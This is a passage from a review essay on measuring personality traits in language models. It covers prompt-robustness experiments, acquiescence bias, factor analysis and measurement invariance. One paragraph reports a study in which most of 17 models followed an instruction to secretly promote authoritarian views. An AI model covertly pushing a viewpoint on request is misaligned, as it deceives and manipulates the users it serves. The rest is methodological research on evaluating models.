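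| A predicted pattern of correlations | Cronbach and Meehl; Campbell and Fiske; Freiesleben. Borsboom and colleagues do not | Yes, if the models differ and the methods are independent enough | Whether a rival attribute, or knowledge of how human traits go together, explains the pattern |
| A causal role inside the model | Borsboom and colleagues, as part of what makes a test valid; Herrmann and Levinstein, as use. Interpretationists such as Dennett do not | No | Whether the cause is lasting or belongs to a role, and whether it carries caution or only cautious wording |

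## Experiments that change the prompt

Robustness to controlled changes in the prompt is the easiest of the five criteria to test. A researcher can reword a question in seconds, put it to the same model thousands of times and compare the answers. Unlike a person who took one test that often, a model without stored memories starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier attempts.

### Why a steady score proves little

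A model might answer 3 to "I am cautious" regardless of the order of the options, the wording of the instruction or the labels on the scale. A model that ignored the question and always printed 3 would be just as consistent. Telling the two apart requires a change that ought to affect the answer, such as more serious consequences for a mistake.

The same experiment should make both kinds of change and measure their effects in the same unit. If reversing the options moves a caution score by 0.3 points, that is a minor flaw when swapping a careful character for a reckless one moves it by 2 points, but a fatal one when the swap moves it by only 0.2.

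Early studies mostly lacked this comparison. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Lindia Tjuatja and others that found option order to be a major source of variation in models' survey answers. Also in 2024, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli reported that personality scores shift with the prompt. These results established that format matters, but a study that varies only the format can't show whether it matters more than the trait.

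Which prompt changes are relevant depends on what the score describes. If it describes a model under a persona prompt, a different persona should change the score. If it describes the model itself, the relevant changes are changes to the situation, and a model with a firm character might rightly ignore an instruction to be reckless.

### Personas against prompt wording

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, combined both kinds of change in one design. They gave two inventories to 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The inventories were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each prompt had five components, and each component came in five versions.

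| Component | The five versions | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Five different characters, such as a 28-year-old who likes yoga, street photography and late-night coding | Yes |
| Persona wording | Five descriptions of the same character | No |
| Task instruction | Five ways of asking for a rating, adapted from earlier studies | No |
| Item wording | "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say", "Is often chatting" and two others | No |
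| Option symbol | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5 | No |

Combining the versions in every possible way gives 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item and model. For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the five option symbols at the point where its answer would begin, rather than having it write an answer. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. For example, a prompt might yield 10 per cent on option 3, 60 per cent on option 4 and 30 per cent on option 5.

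They then measured the difference between two such distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the number of scale points it moves. If one prompt puts all the probability on 4 and another puts it all on 5, the distance is 1. If one puts it all on 1 and the other puts it all on 5, the distance is 4. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both pairs the same distance.

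The last step divides the variation among the components. For one item and one model, the total variation is

SS(total) = (1/N) × the sum of d² over all pairs of prompts

where d is the distance between the two answer distributions and N is 3,125. For a given component, the researchers compute the same kind of sum only within groups of prompts that share a version, for example all prompts with Roman numerals, and add up the groups. The component's share is

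R² = (SS(total) − SS(within)) / SS(total)

If prompts with the same option symbols always produced the same answer, the variation within groups would be zero and the symbols would have a share of 1. If the symbols made no difference, the share would be close to 0. Schwager and colleagues call variation that comes from the four irrelevant components an artifact, and define

artifact share of explained variation = (sum of the four irrelevant R²) / (sum of the four irrelevant R² + R² of the persona)

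As an example with invented numbers, suppose the total variation for "Is talkative" is 100 and the variation within groups that share a persona is 70, so the persona's R² is 0.30. Grouping by instruction instead leaves 80, by option symbol 85, by item wording 96 and by persona wording 99, which gives shares of 0.20, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. These four add up to 0.40, so the artifact share is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57 per cent. Each irrelevant component explains less of the variation than the persona does, but together they explain more. The remaining 0.30 comes from combinations of components, as when Roman numerals disrupt the model's answers under only one instruction.

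A ratio does not show absolute size, so a persona with a share of 0.03 against artifacts with a total of 0.04 would also give 57 per cent. The researchers therefore also report the average distance between answers to prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways. On the Big Five Inventory, this distance in scale points was as follows.

| Model family | Average distance, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
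| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.82 (1 billion), 0.68 (3), 0.58 (8) |
| Qwen3 | 1.05 (0.6 billion), 0.72 (1.7), 0.60 (4), 0.63 (8), 0.58 (14) |
| Ministral 3 | 0.50 (3 billion), 0.64 (8), 0.59 (14) |
| Gemma 4 | 0.54 (E2B, the smaller), 0.64 (E4B) |

Irrelevant changes to the prompt moved the answers by half a point or more on a five-point scale, and greater size helped only in the Llama and Qwen families. In almost every model, changing the task instruction or the option symbol had more effect than rewording the item or the persona. Qwen models were most sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. Unlike smaller Qwen models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters was also sensitive to the wording of items.

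The smallest models' answers varied little with the prompt. Changing some components had little effect on the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, and Schwager and colleagues attribute this to a failure to process those components, since the persona had almost no effect either. The persona's share grew as models approached 14 billion parameters, but even near that size the artifact share exceeded 50 per cent for some items of the Big Five Inventory. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share between 80 and 100 per cent in most models.

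These percentages depend on the personas. As Schwager and colleagues concede, the models had little to go on, since a sketch about yoga and photography gives little information about how talkative someone is and even less about psychopathy. More distinctive personas, such as a meticulous accountant and a reckless stunt pilot, would probably have increased the persona's share and reduced that of the artifacts. The percentages also depend on whether the rewordings really mean the same thing. One version of the 28-year-old turns someone who puts off reviewing her finances into someone under "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which could reasonably raise a neuroticism score. Schwager and colleagues answer that the wordings most open to this objection changed the answers least. That is a fair reply for personas and items, but it works less well for the instructions, because one of the five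 tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description and the others give no such hint.

The study did not test reversed options or models above 14 billion parameters, and it had no human comparison group. People react to the order and format of survey questions, so some of this variation might appear in human answers too.

### Question order, size, reasoning and conversation history

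Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used the same two inventories to test much larger models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). They collected over two million responses from 29 models, the largest of which, among those of known size, has 671 billion parameters.

In the basic experiment, the model answered one item at a time in a single conversation, so its earlier answers stayed in its context. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 random orders and set the temperature to 0, the least random setting, so differences between runs came almost entirely from the earlier questions and answers. They measured instability as the standard deviation of each item's answers across runs.

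Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this is a modest variation on any one item. A trait score averages about nine items, and if the items varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would be only about 0.1. But they may not be independent, since the later answers in a run all follow the same earlier ones.

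Larger models gave steadier answers, but Tosato and colleagues suggest that part of this may be an artifact of the rating scale. These models also described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, with averages outside the usual human range, and a model that already answers near 5 has little room to vary.

Two further changes had different effects on small and large models.

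| Change | 19 models below 50 billion parameters | 4 models above |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the items, compared with shuffling them | No significant difference | More variable (p < 0.01) |
| Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation | More variable (p < 0.001) | Less variable (p < 0.001) |

The test couldn't produce such small p-values from four models alone, so they must have been calculated from the many items that each model answered. They are good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about other models.

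Models answered less consistently when they wrote out intermediate reasoning steps first. Tosato and colleagues ran these comparisons at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more with each increase in reasoning effort, and those of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it. The GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave, so they were more confident within each run even though their answers varied more between runs. The researchers suggest that a model generates different justifications in different runs, which lead to different ratings.

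Rewriting the items to suit language models, for instance changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before (p = 0.286). Items that make no sense for a machine are therefore not the main cause of the variation.

The scores did respond to relevant changes. Prompts describing an antisocial person or someone with schizophrenia lowered the desirable traits and raised the undesirable ones, and a teacher persona did the reverse. But Tosato and colleagues analysed these shifts separately from the instability in the scores and did not divide the variation between the two, so their results don't show which is larger. Their suggestion that current models lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency" goes well beyond this evidence, because they used only questionnaire ratings and had no comparison group of people answering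 the same items in shuffled order.

Steady self-ratings can also mislead. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a persona changed their self-ratings by an average of 0.20 points or less between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points. If the observers were right, the self-ratings did not reflect a real change.

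### Whether the method of reading answers exaggerates instability

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. Some scoring programs use the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of a written answer. Others search the output for an exact string and mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. The researchers gave seven models questions in 12 formats, scored the answers with such methods, and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

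On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the formats under the crude method, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between formats from 0.30 to 0.92. It made almost no difference on mathematics problems, where the scoring program could already recognize equivalent expressions.

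A stable average can still hide unstable answers. When people checked a sample of the answers by hand, all 12 formats led to the same verdict for 73 per cent of the questions, and for only 52 per cent of a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy hides these reversals, and a trait score averaged over items can do the same. Hua and colleagues also studied only questions with correct answers. An item such as "I am cautious" has no reference answer, so a judge has to place the reply on a scale, which is harder than recognizing that two phrases mean the same thing.

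Their objection does apply to Schwager and colleagues, who took probabilities at the first position of the answer. A model that would naturally write "My answer is 4" puts much of its probability there on "My". Two of the Ministral models put about a third of their probability on something other than the options. Schwager and colleagues reply that the two largest Qwen3 models put about 2 per cent or less elsewhere and were still unstable. This shows that probability placed outside the options can't be the whole explanation, but not that the models' written answers would have been equally unstable.

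Ahnert and colleagues tested this more directly by having ten open models predict how particular Americans and Germans would answer political survey questions, using eight ways of obtaining an answer. Each question appeared in four formats, with options as full text or with letters, and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well the predictions agreed across formats, measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

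| How the researchers obtained the answer | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The model writes one of the permitted options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| The model answers freely, then classifies its answer | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Among the larger models, answers measured by first-token probabilities looked far less stable than written answers. So Hua and colleagues are right about that method, and the instability that Schwager and colleagues measured is probably too high for models that write their answers. Models restricted to the permitted options were nearly as consistent as models that answered freely, so forcing a choice was not the problem. The small models were unstable with every method. Even at the best figure, 0.76, a fair number of predictions changed with the layout, although these predictions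 were about other people's opinions, not the models' own traits.

The objection is weaker against Tosato and colleagues. Their program extracted ratings from written answers in several formats, and they discarded the whole run if even one answer was unreadable. Rigid matching could therefore have made them lose data, but it could hardly have changed a rating from 4 to 2.

Forced choice may also mislead in a different way, by producing consistent answers that don't predict how models respond to ordinary requests. Schwager and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paul Röttger and others in which models gave different answers when forced to choose than when unconstrained. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, measured authoritarian attitudes in 17 models with questionnaires and with everyday requests, such as one for a policy statement. When they reversed the order of the options,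 the models' average scores correlated 0.93 with the original ones for forced choices and 0.73 for free answers. Forced choice was therefore more consistent, though part of the gap may come from the judges that scored the free answers, which caught only 38 per cent of the authoritarian ones in a check. Yet the forced choices did not correlate with how often the models expressed authoritarian views in response to the everyday requests (0.01), whereas the free answers correlated 0.65. That comparison covered only 14 models, so the second figure is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.91).

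Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that both self-ratings and judged free answers shift with small changes in the prompt, and propose reading the trait from activations. They prompt a model to show a trait and to avoid it, and have a judge score both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They then find where the model's activations under a neutral prompt fall on the line between the activations under the other two. In an invented example, if the answers score 10 when the model avoids the trait and 90 when it shows it, and the neutral activations lie 60 per cent of the way from avoiding to showing, the model's score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

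Ma and colleagues report that this score is much steadier than the alternatives when they vary the questionnaire or the role. Steadiness alone is ambiguous, since the model that always prints 3 is also steady. To indicate a real trait, the score would also have to rise when something makes the model more anxious, such as further training on anxious dialogue.

### Evidence on large current models

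In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven inventories in Chinese and English to nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sent each item as a separate request and repeated the set five times. They then tried a second instruction with the same meaning. Scores changed little for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version but more for other models, sometimes in one language only. However, the researchers used the first instruction in April 2026 and the second in June, and the providers may have altered their models in between.

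A classifier trained on the models' answers from the other runs identified which model had produced a given run 81 to 83 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. When trained on the English answers, it still identified the models from their Chinese answers up to 78 per cent of the time. Something specific to each model therefore persists across languages, but it need not be a trait, because a habit of choosing 4 would also identify a model. The next section covers agreement bias and reverse-keyed items. Shao and colleagues did not include a prompt change that should have shifted a particular trait. They also asked each item separately, so their results exclude the effect of earlier answers that Tosato and colleagues had found.

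The study of authoritarian attitudes comes closer to testing invariance and sensitivity together. It covers 17 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Einwiller and colleagues reversed the options and also instructed the models to secretly promote authoritarian views. With this instruction, agreement with authoritarian statements rose in 15 of the 17 models, and most went from disagreeing to agreeing. The models' responses to everyday requests changed in the same direction. This shows that the measures can detect the attitude when it is present, and that most of these models will adopt it on request.

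The two exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, whose agreement fell slightly because it refused to comply, and YandexGPT 5 Lite, whose answers did not change. Einwiller and colleagues count both as robust but can't explain the second result. YandexGPT 5 Lite has 8 billion parameters and may have failed to act on the instruction, much as the smallest models in the persona experiment failed to use their personas. A useful control would be an equally covert instruction to promote something harmless, such as gardening. If that changed the model's answers, the lack of change on authoritarianism would look like a disposition.

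## Personality questionnaires given to models

A model's caution score can stay the same however the questions are reworded and still measure something other than caution. Psychologists check for this by looking at how a questionnaire's items relate to one another and to other tests, and researchers have made similar checks on language models since 2022. Some concluded that models answer personality inventories about as coherently as people do, while others concluded that the answers have no meaningful structure. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups defined a respondent differently.

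### The first studies

In 2022 Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the HEXACO-60, a 60-item inventory that measures honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Later accounts of the results differ. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* describes them as similar to human samples in some conditions, while Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, stress that the answers were inconsistent. In the 2022 preprint *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?*, Li and colleagues reported more psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism in GPT models than in the average person. According to *Personality testing of large language models*, they tested three models on these dark traits and on the Big Five.

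Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) explained in *AI Psychometrics* why one might expect models to have personality scores. The text that models learn from contains traces of its writers' personalities, values and biases, so a model acquires traits "metaphorically speaking", and these may influence what it writes.

Comparing a model's average score with a human average assumes that the model has the trait being measured. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, point out that a model will always produce some response to a questionnaire, and that an average can be calculated from the responses whether or not the trait exists.

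### Simulating many respondents

Reliability and validity depend on differences between respondents, so Serapio-García and colleagues had each model answer as 1,250 simulated respondents. Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a description, then gave one of 50 short biographies, such as that of someone who likes mushroom ravioli, never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The prompt ended with one of five introductions to the item, the item itself, and one of five ways of listing the answer options. Combining the biographies, introductions and option lists gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 respondents.

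Each simulated respondent answered 419 items. Of these, 300 came from the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain counterpart of the NEO inventory, and 44 from the Big Five Inventory. The other 75 came from 11 tests of related qualities, including mood, aggression, values and creativity. The researchers presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not affect later ones, and ranked the answer options by the probability that the model assigned to them. (Hua and colleagues later criticized scoring of this kind, as the previous section explained.)

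A model passed only if its answers met four requirements:

- The items of each scale agree with one another, as measured by Cronbach's alpha and two similar statistics (reliability).
- The two inventories correlate strongly on the same trait, for instance extraversion with extraversion (convergent validity).
- These correlations exceed those between different traits, for instance extraversion with agreeableness, by at least 0.40 on average (discriminant validity).
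- The scores correlate with the 11 other tests as strongly as they do in people, and in the same direction (criterion validity).

The 18 models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. All six base models failed. The alphas of the base model PaLM 62B, for example, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while those of two post-trained models of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among post-trained models, the larger ones generally did better. The table shows some of the results. The gap in the last column is the difference between the two kinds of correlation in the other two columns.

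| Model | Same trait, two inventories | Gap to different traits | Different traits, two inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
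| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Five of the 18 models reached a gap of 0.40. Four of them are in the table, and the fifth is Flan-PaLMChilla 62B. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini fell just short.

The correlations with the other tests also resembled human ones in the larger post-trained models. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security, and the conscientiousness scores of Flan-PaLM 540B correlated 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59 with these values. Openness correlates with creativity in people, and it also did in the larger post-trained PaLM and Llama 2 models, but the correlation was negative in the base model PaLM 62B.

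In a further experiment, the researchers described characters with trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, for example from least to most extraverted. In 11 of 12 models, the order of the scores closely matched the order of the levels, with rank correlations averaging 0.80 or more. By the criteria set out earlier, this is evidence of sensitivity.

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* appeared in peer-reviewed form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Cambridge Judge Business School described it as the first scientifically validated framework for personality tests of popular chatbots.

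The study is strong evidence that some models can play many characters coherently. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves call the personality "synthetic" and write of models emulating human traits. The base models' failure fits this reading. They learned from the same kind of text as their post-trained versions, and what post-training adds is above all the ability to follow an instruction, such as one to answer like the person described. (A base model that cannot follow the instruction may also simply give no usable answers, so its failure says little about whether it has traits of its own.)

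The evidence for separate traits is weaker than "passed" implies. Even in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores on different traits correlate at about 0.4, whereas in people the Big Five correlate only weakly. A simulated respondent who is more agreeable than the others is therefore likely to differ from them on other traits too, perhaps because the model gives each biography a generally good or bad character. Campbell and Fiske also asked for different methods, but the two inventories and the 11 other tests are all questionnaires answered under the same biographies and layouts.

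### Agreement with an item and its opposite

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without biographies, a 50-item Big Five inventory that more than a million people had answered online. For each respondent, they flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average of the flipped answers from the average for the forward-keyed items. They called the difference agree bias. A respondent who pays attention to content should score close to 0, and one who always answers 5 scores 4.

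People averaged close to 0, as expected. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. On a five-point scale, a model that scores 1.5 might average 4.25 on statements that it is outgoing, organized and so on, and 3.25 on statements that it is the opposite, so it tends to agree with both.

The researchers then simulated respondents using 100 personas from Serapio-García's group. Each model answered the 60 items of the BFI-2, a revised Big Five Inventory, once per persona. If the inventory works as it does in people, a factor analysis should sort the items into five groups, one per trait, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends of each. None of the three models produced this pattern. GPT-4 came closest, partly separating forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

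They measured the mismatch with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a preset assignment of items to factors reproduces the observed correlations. On the comparative fit index, a common measure of this, 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. The five-factor scheme scored 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.24 to 0.36 for GPT-3.5, and 0.29 to 0.32 for Llama 2.

People scored only 0.71 on a related inventory, so GPT-4's score was closer to theirs than theirs was to the minimum for an acceptable fit. The difference between GPT-4 and people became clearer when the researchers tried a scheme with three sub-scales for each trait and a separate factor for the tendency to agree. The human data then fit acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation found no solution for any language model. The small sample, only 100 respondents for 60 items, may partly explain such failures.

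Cronbach's alpha did not reveal these problems. It averaged 0.90 or more for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha measures reliability only if the assumed factor structure fits the data, so these values mean little. The same concern applies to Serapio-García's study, which relied on alpha and similar statistics and checked the factor structure only in an exploratory analysis.

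### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues draw a conclusion about comparisons between models and people. To say that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person, one has to assume that the inventory measures agreeableness in the same way in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they test it before they compare, say, respondents in two countries. Formally, it means that

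F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of the answers x, w is the respondent's level of the trait, and v is the group the respondent belongs to. Two respondents with the same level of a trait should give the same answers on average, whichever group they come from.

This can fail in several ways, which are easier to see if we write the answer to one item as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

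An item's loading is how much the answer changes with the trait, and its intercept is the expected answer when the trait is 0. If "I am cautious" has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0 in people, someone whose caution is 3 usually answers 3. A model that tends to agree might have the same loading but an intercept of 1, so it would usually answer 4 at the same level of caution. A tester who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that the model is more cautious. If the model's loading were 0, its answer would not depend on its caution.

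Researchers test invariance in steps. They first require equal loadings in both groups, then equal intercepts as well, and finally equal amounts of noise. Comparing the groups' averages requires passing the first two steps. But the test presupposes that the factor structure fits each group separately. It fitted none of the three models, so Sühr and colleagues could not begin the test. They infer that either these models lack personality in the human sense or the inventory measures something else in them.

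Peereboom and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared three GPT models with 365 people in Britain. They ran each model 401 times, without personas, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1. The models and the people answered the HEXACO-60 and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures traits such as psychopathy and entitlement. The dark-trait scale was published after the training data of GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4 ended, so those two models could not have memorized it.

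GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the dark-trait items shared too little variation to form factors. When people answered the HEXACO-60, the items mostly grouped as the theory predicts, though the theory's factor structure fitted their answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fitting that structure produced impossible values or no solution, and exploratory factor analysis found mostly arbitrary groups. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they measured. This looks more like a reaction to the wording than a personality dimension.

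In people, honesty-humility correlated between −0.33 and −0.57 with the four dark traits. For GPT-4 the correlations were between −0.22 and −0.24. These have the same sign as in people, and an earlier researcher might have reported them as evidence that the questionnaires are valid for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 they were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits. Average scores don't show this pattern. On their own they would have seemed alarming, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage.

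However, the missing factor structure does not show that the models lack traits. If one person filled in the HEXACO-60 four hundred times, the answers would vary with mood, boredom and slips, and a factor analysis would not find the six dimensions either, because those describe differences between people. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that, even in an individual, the dark traits should still correlate negatively with honesty-humility. This reply is weak because one respondent's fluctuations need not follow the same pattern as the differences between people.

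### Separating trait from bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff avoided this difficulty by comparing models with each other. They treated 56 post-trained models as respondents, testing each in its default state at temperature 0, with a new conversation for every item. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models. The study used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, with questionnaires and choices between gambles, and 1,507 people had completed them.

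The first section set out their response equation and the two estimates that follow from it. With m for the midpoint of the scale, and F and R for a respondent's average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the estimates are

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on statements such as "I choose my words with care" and 3.6 on statements such as "I jump into things without thinking", on a scale whose midpoint is 3. Its estimated caution is then 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, barely above the midpoint, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a caution score of 4.0, while using only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.6 to 2.4 and make the model look rather rash. The gap of 1.6 between these scores is twice the bias. Sühr and colleagues call this gap agree bias, so their values of 0.6 for GPT-4 and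 1.5 for GPT-3.5 correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75 here.

The same reasoning shows how much of the difference between respondents comes from bias. A respondent with a stronger trait has a higher F and a lower R, while one with a stronger bias has a higher F and a higher R. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R across respondents is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. When there are enough items for the noise to average out, F and R each have a variance equal to the sum of the two, and if ρ is the correlation between F and R,

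share of bias = (1 + ρ)/2

On neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people, so bias accounted for 9 per cent of the differences between them. In models ρ was +0.68, so bias accounted for 84 per cent. Over all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations for models fell to between 0.55 and 0.74, so bias would still account for more than three quarters of the differences.

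More capable models had less of the bias but still had some. Among the open models, larger ones had slightly less, but the correlations with size were weak (between −0.14 and −0.25) and not statistically significant. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Across all instruments that allow the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. Most of the 56 models were small open ones, so the distortion in a leading commercial model is probably less than the figure of 81 to 90 per cent suggests, but ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate.

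Bias also explains why inventories can look reliable in models. Suppose the answers to ten items reflect only a habit of agreeing, and any two of them correlate at 0.6 across models. If all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is 0.94. If five are reverse-keyed, flipping their scores makes 25 of the 45 pairs correlate at −0.6, which lowers the average correlation to −0.07 and makes alpha negative. Meyer and colleagues found almost the same pattern across the 29 instruments, where the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.95). Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and fell as low as −0.52 on a balanced behavioural task. In people the relation was much weaker (−0.41), and balanced instruments remained consistent.

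The pattern held when the researchers reversed the answer options, kept earlier items in the conversation or read the answers from probabilities. Reverse-keyed items without a negation gave nearly the same result, so the cause wasn't models misreading "not". The pattern also appeared in the behavioural tasks, so replacing questions about risk with gambles doesn't help unless the position of the risky option varies.

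Meyer and colleagues could not say where the bias comes from. Some models leaned towards disagreement, which a habit of pleasing the user would not explain. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory (0.51 against 0.30), which might be because training text contains more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, the better result for personality partly reflects familiarity with the tests.

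The analysis has two limits as evidence against real traits. First, it only divides up differences between models, so it would miss a trait that all 56 shared equally. However, the estimated traits in this panel clustered around the midpoint of the scale, whereas a strong shared trait would move them away from it. Second, the equation counts as trait anything that moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers apart. A model that describes itself favourably, agreeing that it is careful and denying that it is rash, gets a high trait estimate whether or not it behaves that way. Some of the remaining 10 to 19 per cent may therefore also reflect something other than a disposition. The next section covers whether self-descriptions predict behaviour.

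### Few differences among 244 models

*Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the suspicion about favourable self-descriptions. The researchers first assessed whether five Big Five inventories have content validity for language models, meaning that their items are relevant to the respondent and cover the construct. The original items did not have sufficient content validity, but items adapted for models could. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

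Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variation in scores. Meyer and colleagues attributed 81 to 90 per cent of the systematic differences between models to bias. These findings are compatible, because models can differ little on these inventories and most of that difference can still come from bias.

Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. In people, agreeableness only weakly predicts how organized someone is, but in these models it predicts it almost perfectly. Comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions suggested that post-training was a reason, since it shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. If scores varied mainly along a single dimension, from less to more socially approved self-descriptions, the four traits would be highly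 correlated. This might also explain part of the 0.4 correlation between different traits in Serapio-García's data, though the respondents there were simulated characters.

Researchers continue to use the inventories. *FATE-5* (October 2026) describes them as an important tool for analysing personality in models, but notes that scores vary with wording and that models may have seen the items in pretraining. Researchers have also responded by writing questionnaires for models. The one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has five factors that don't match the Big Five. A later section covers this approach.

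### Stable differences that questionnaires miss

Kriegmair and Wulff's study of word ratings, published in April 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion from Wulff's paper with Meyer and Garcia, published two months later. Ten open models gave 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities. The relevant part of each rating is the combined term for model and word, which excludes what all models share and each model's general tendency to rate high or low.

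This combined term accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for whether it seems masculine or feminine. In simulated data without the term, the statistical procedure attributed less than 0.033 per cent of the variation to it, so chance cannot explain the result.

Kriegmair and Wulff also tested whether a model's deviations on different qualities are related. For each model, they used its deviations on 13 qualities to predict its deviations on the fourteenth. Depending on the model, these predictions were 1.74 to 3.43 times as good as predictions from other models' deviations. A model thus has a recognizable pattern of judgment that goes beyond response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff call this pattern machine individuality.

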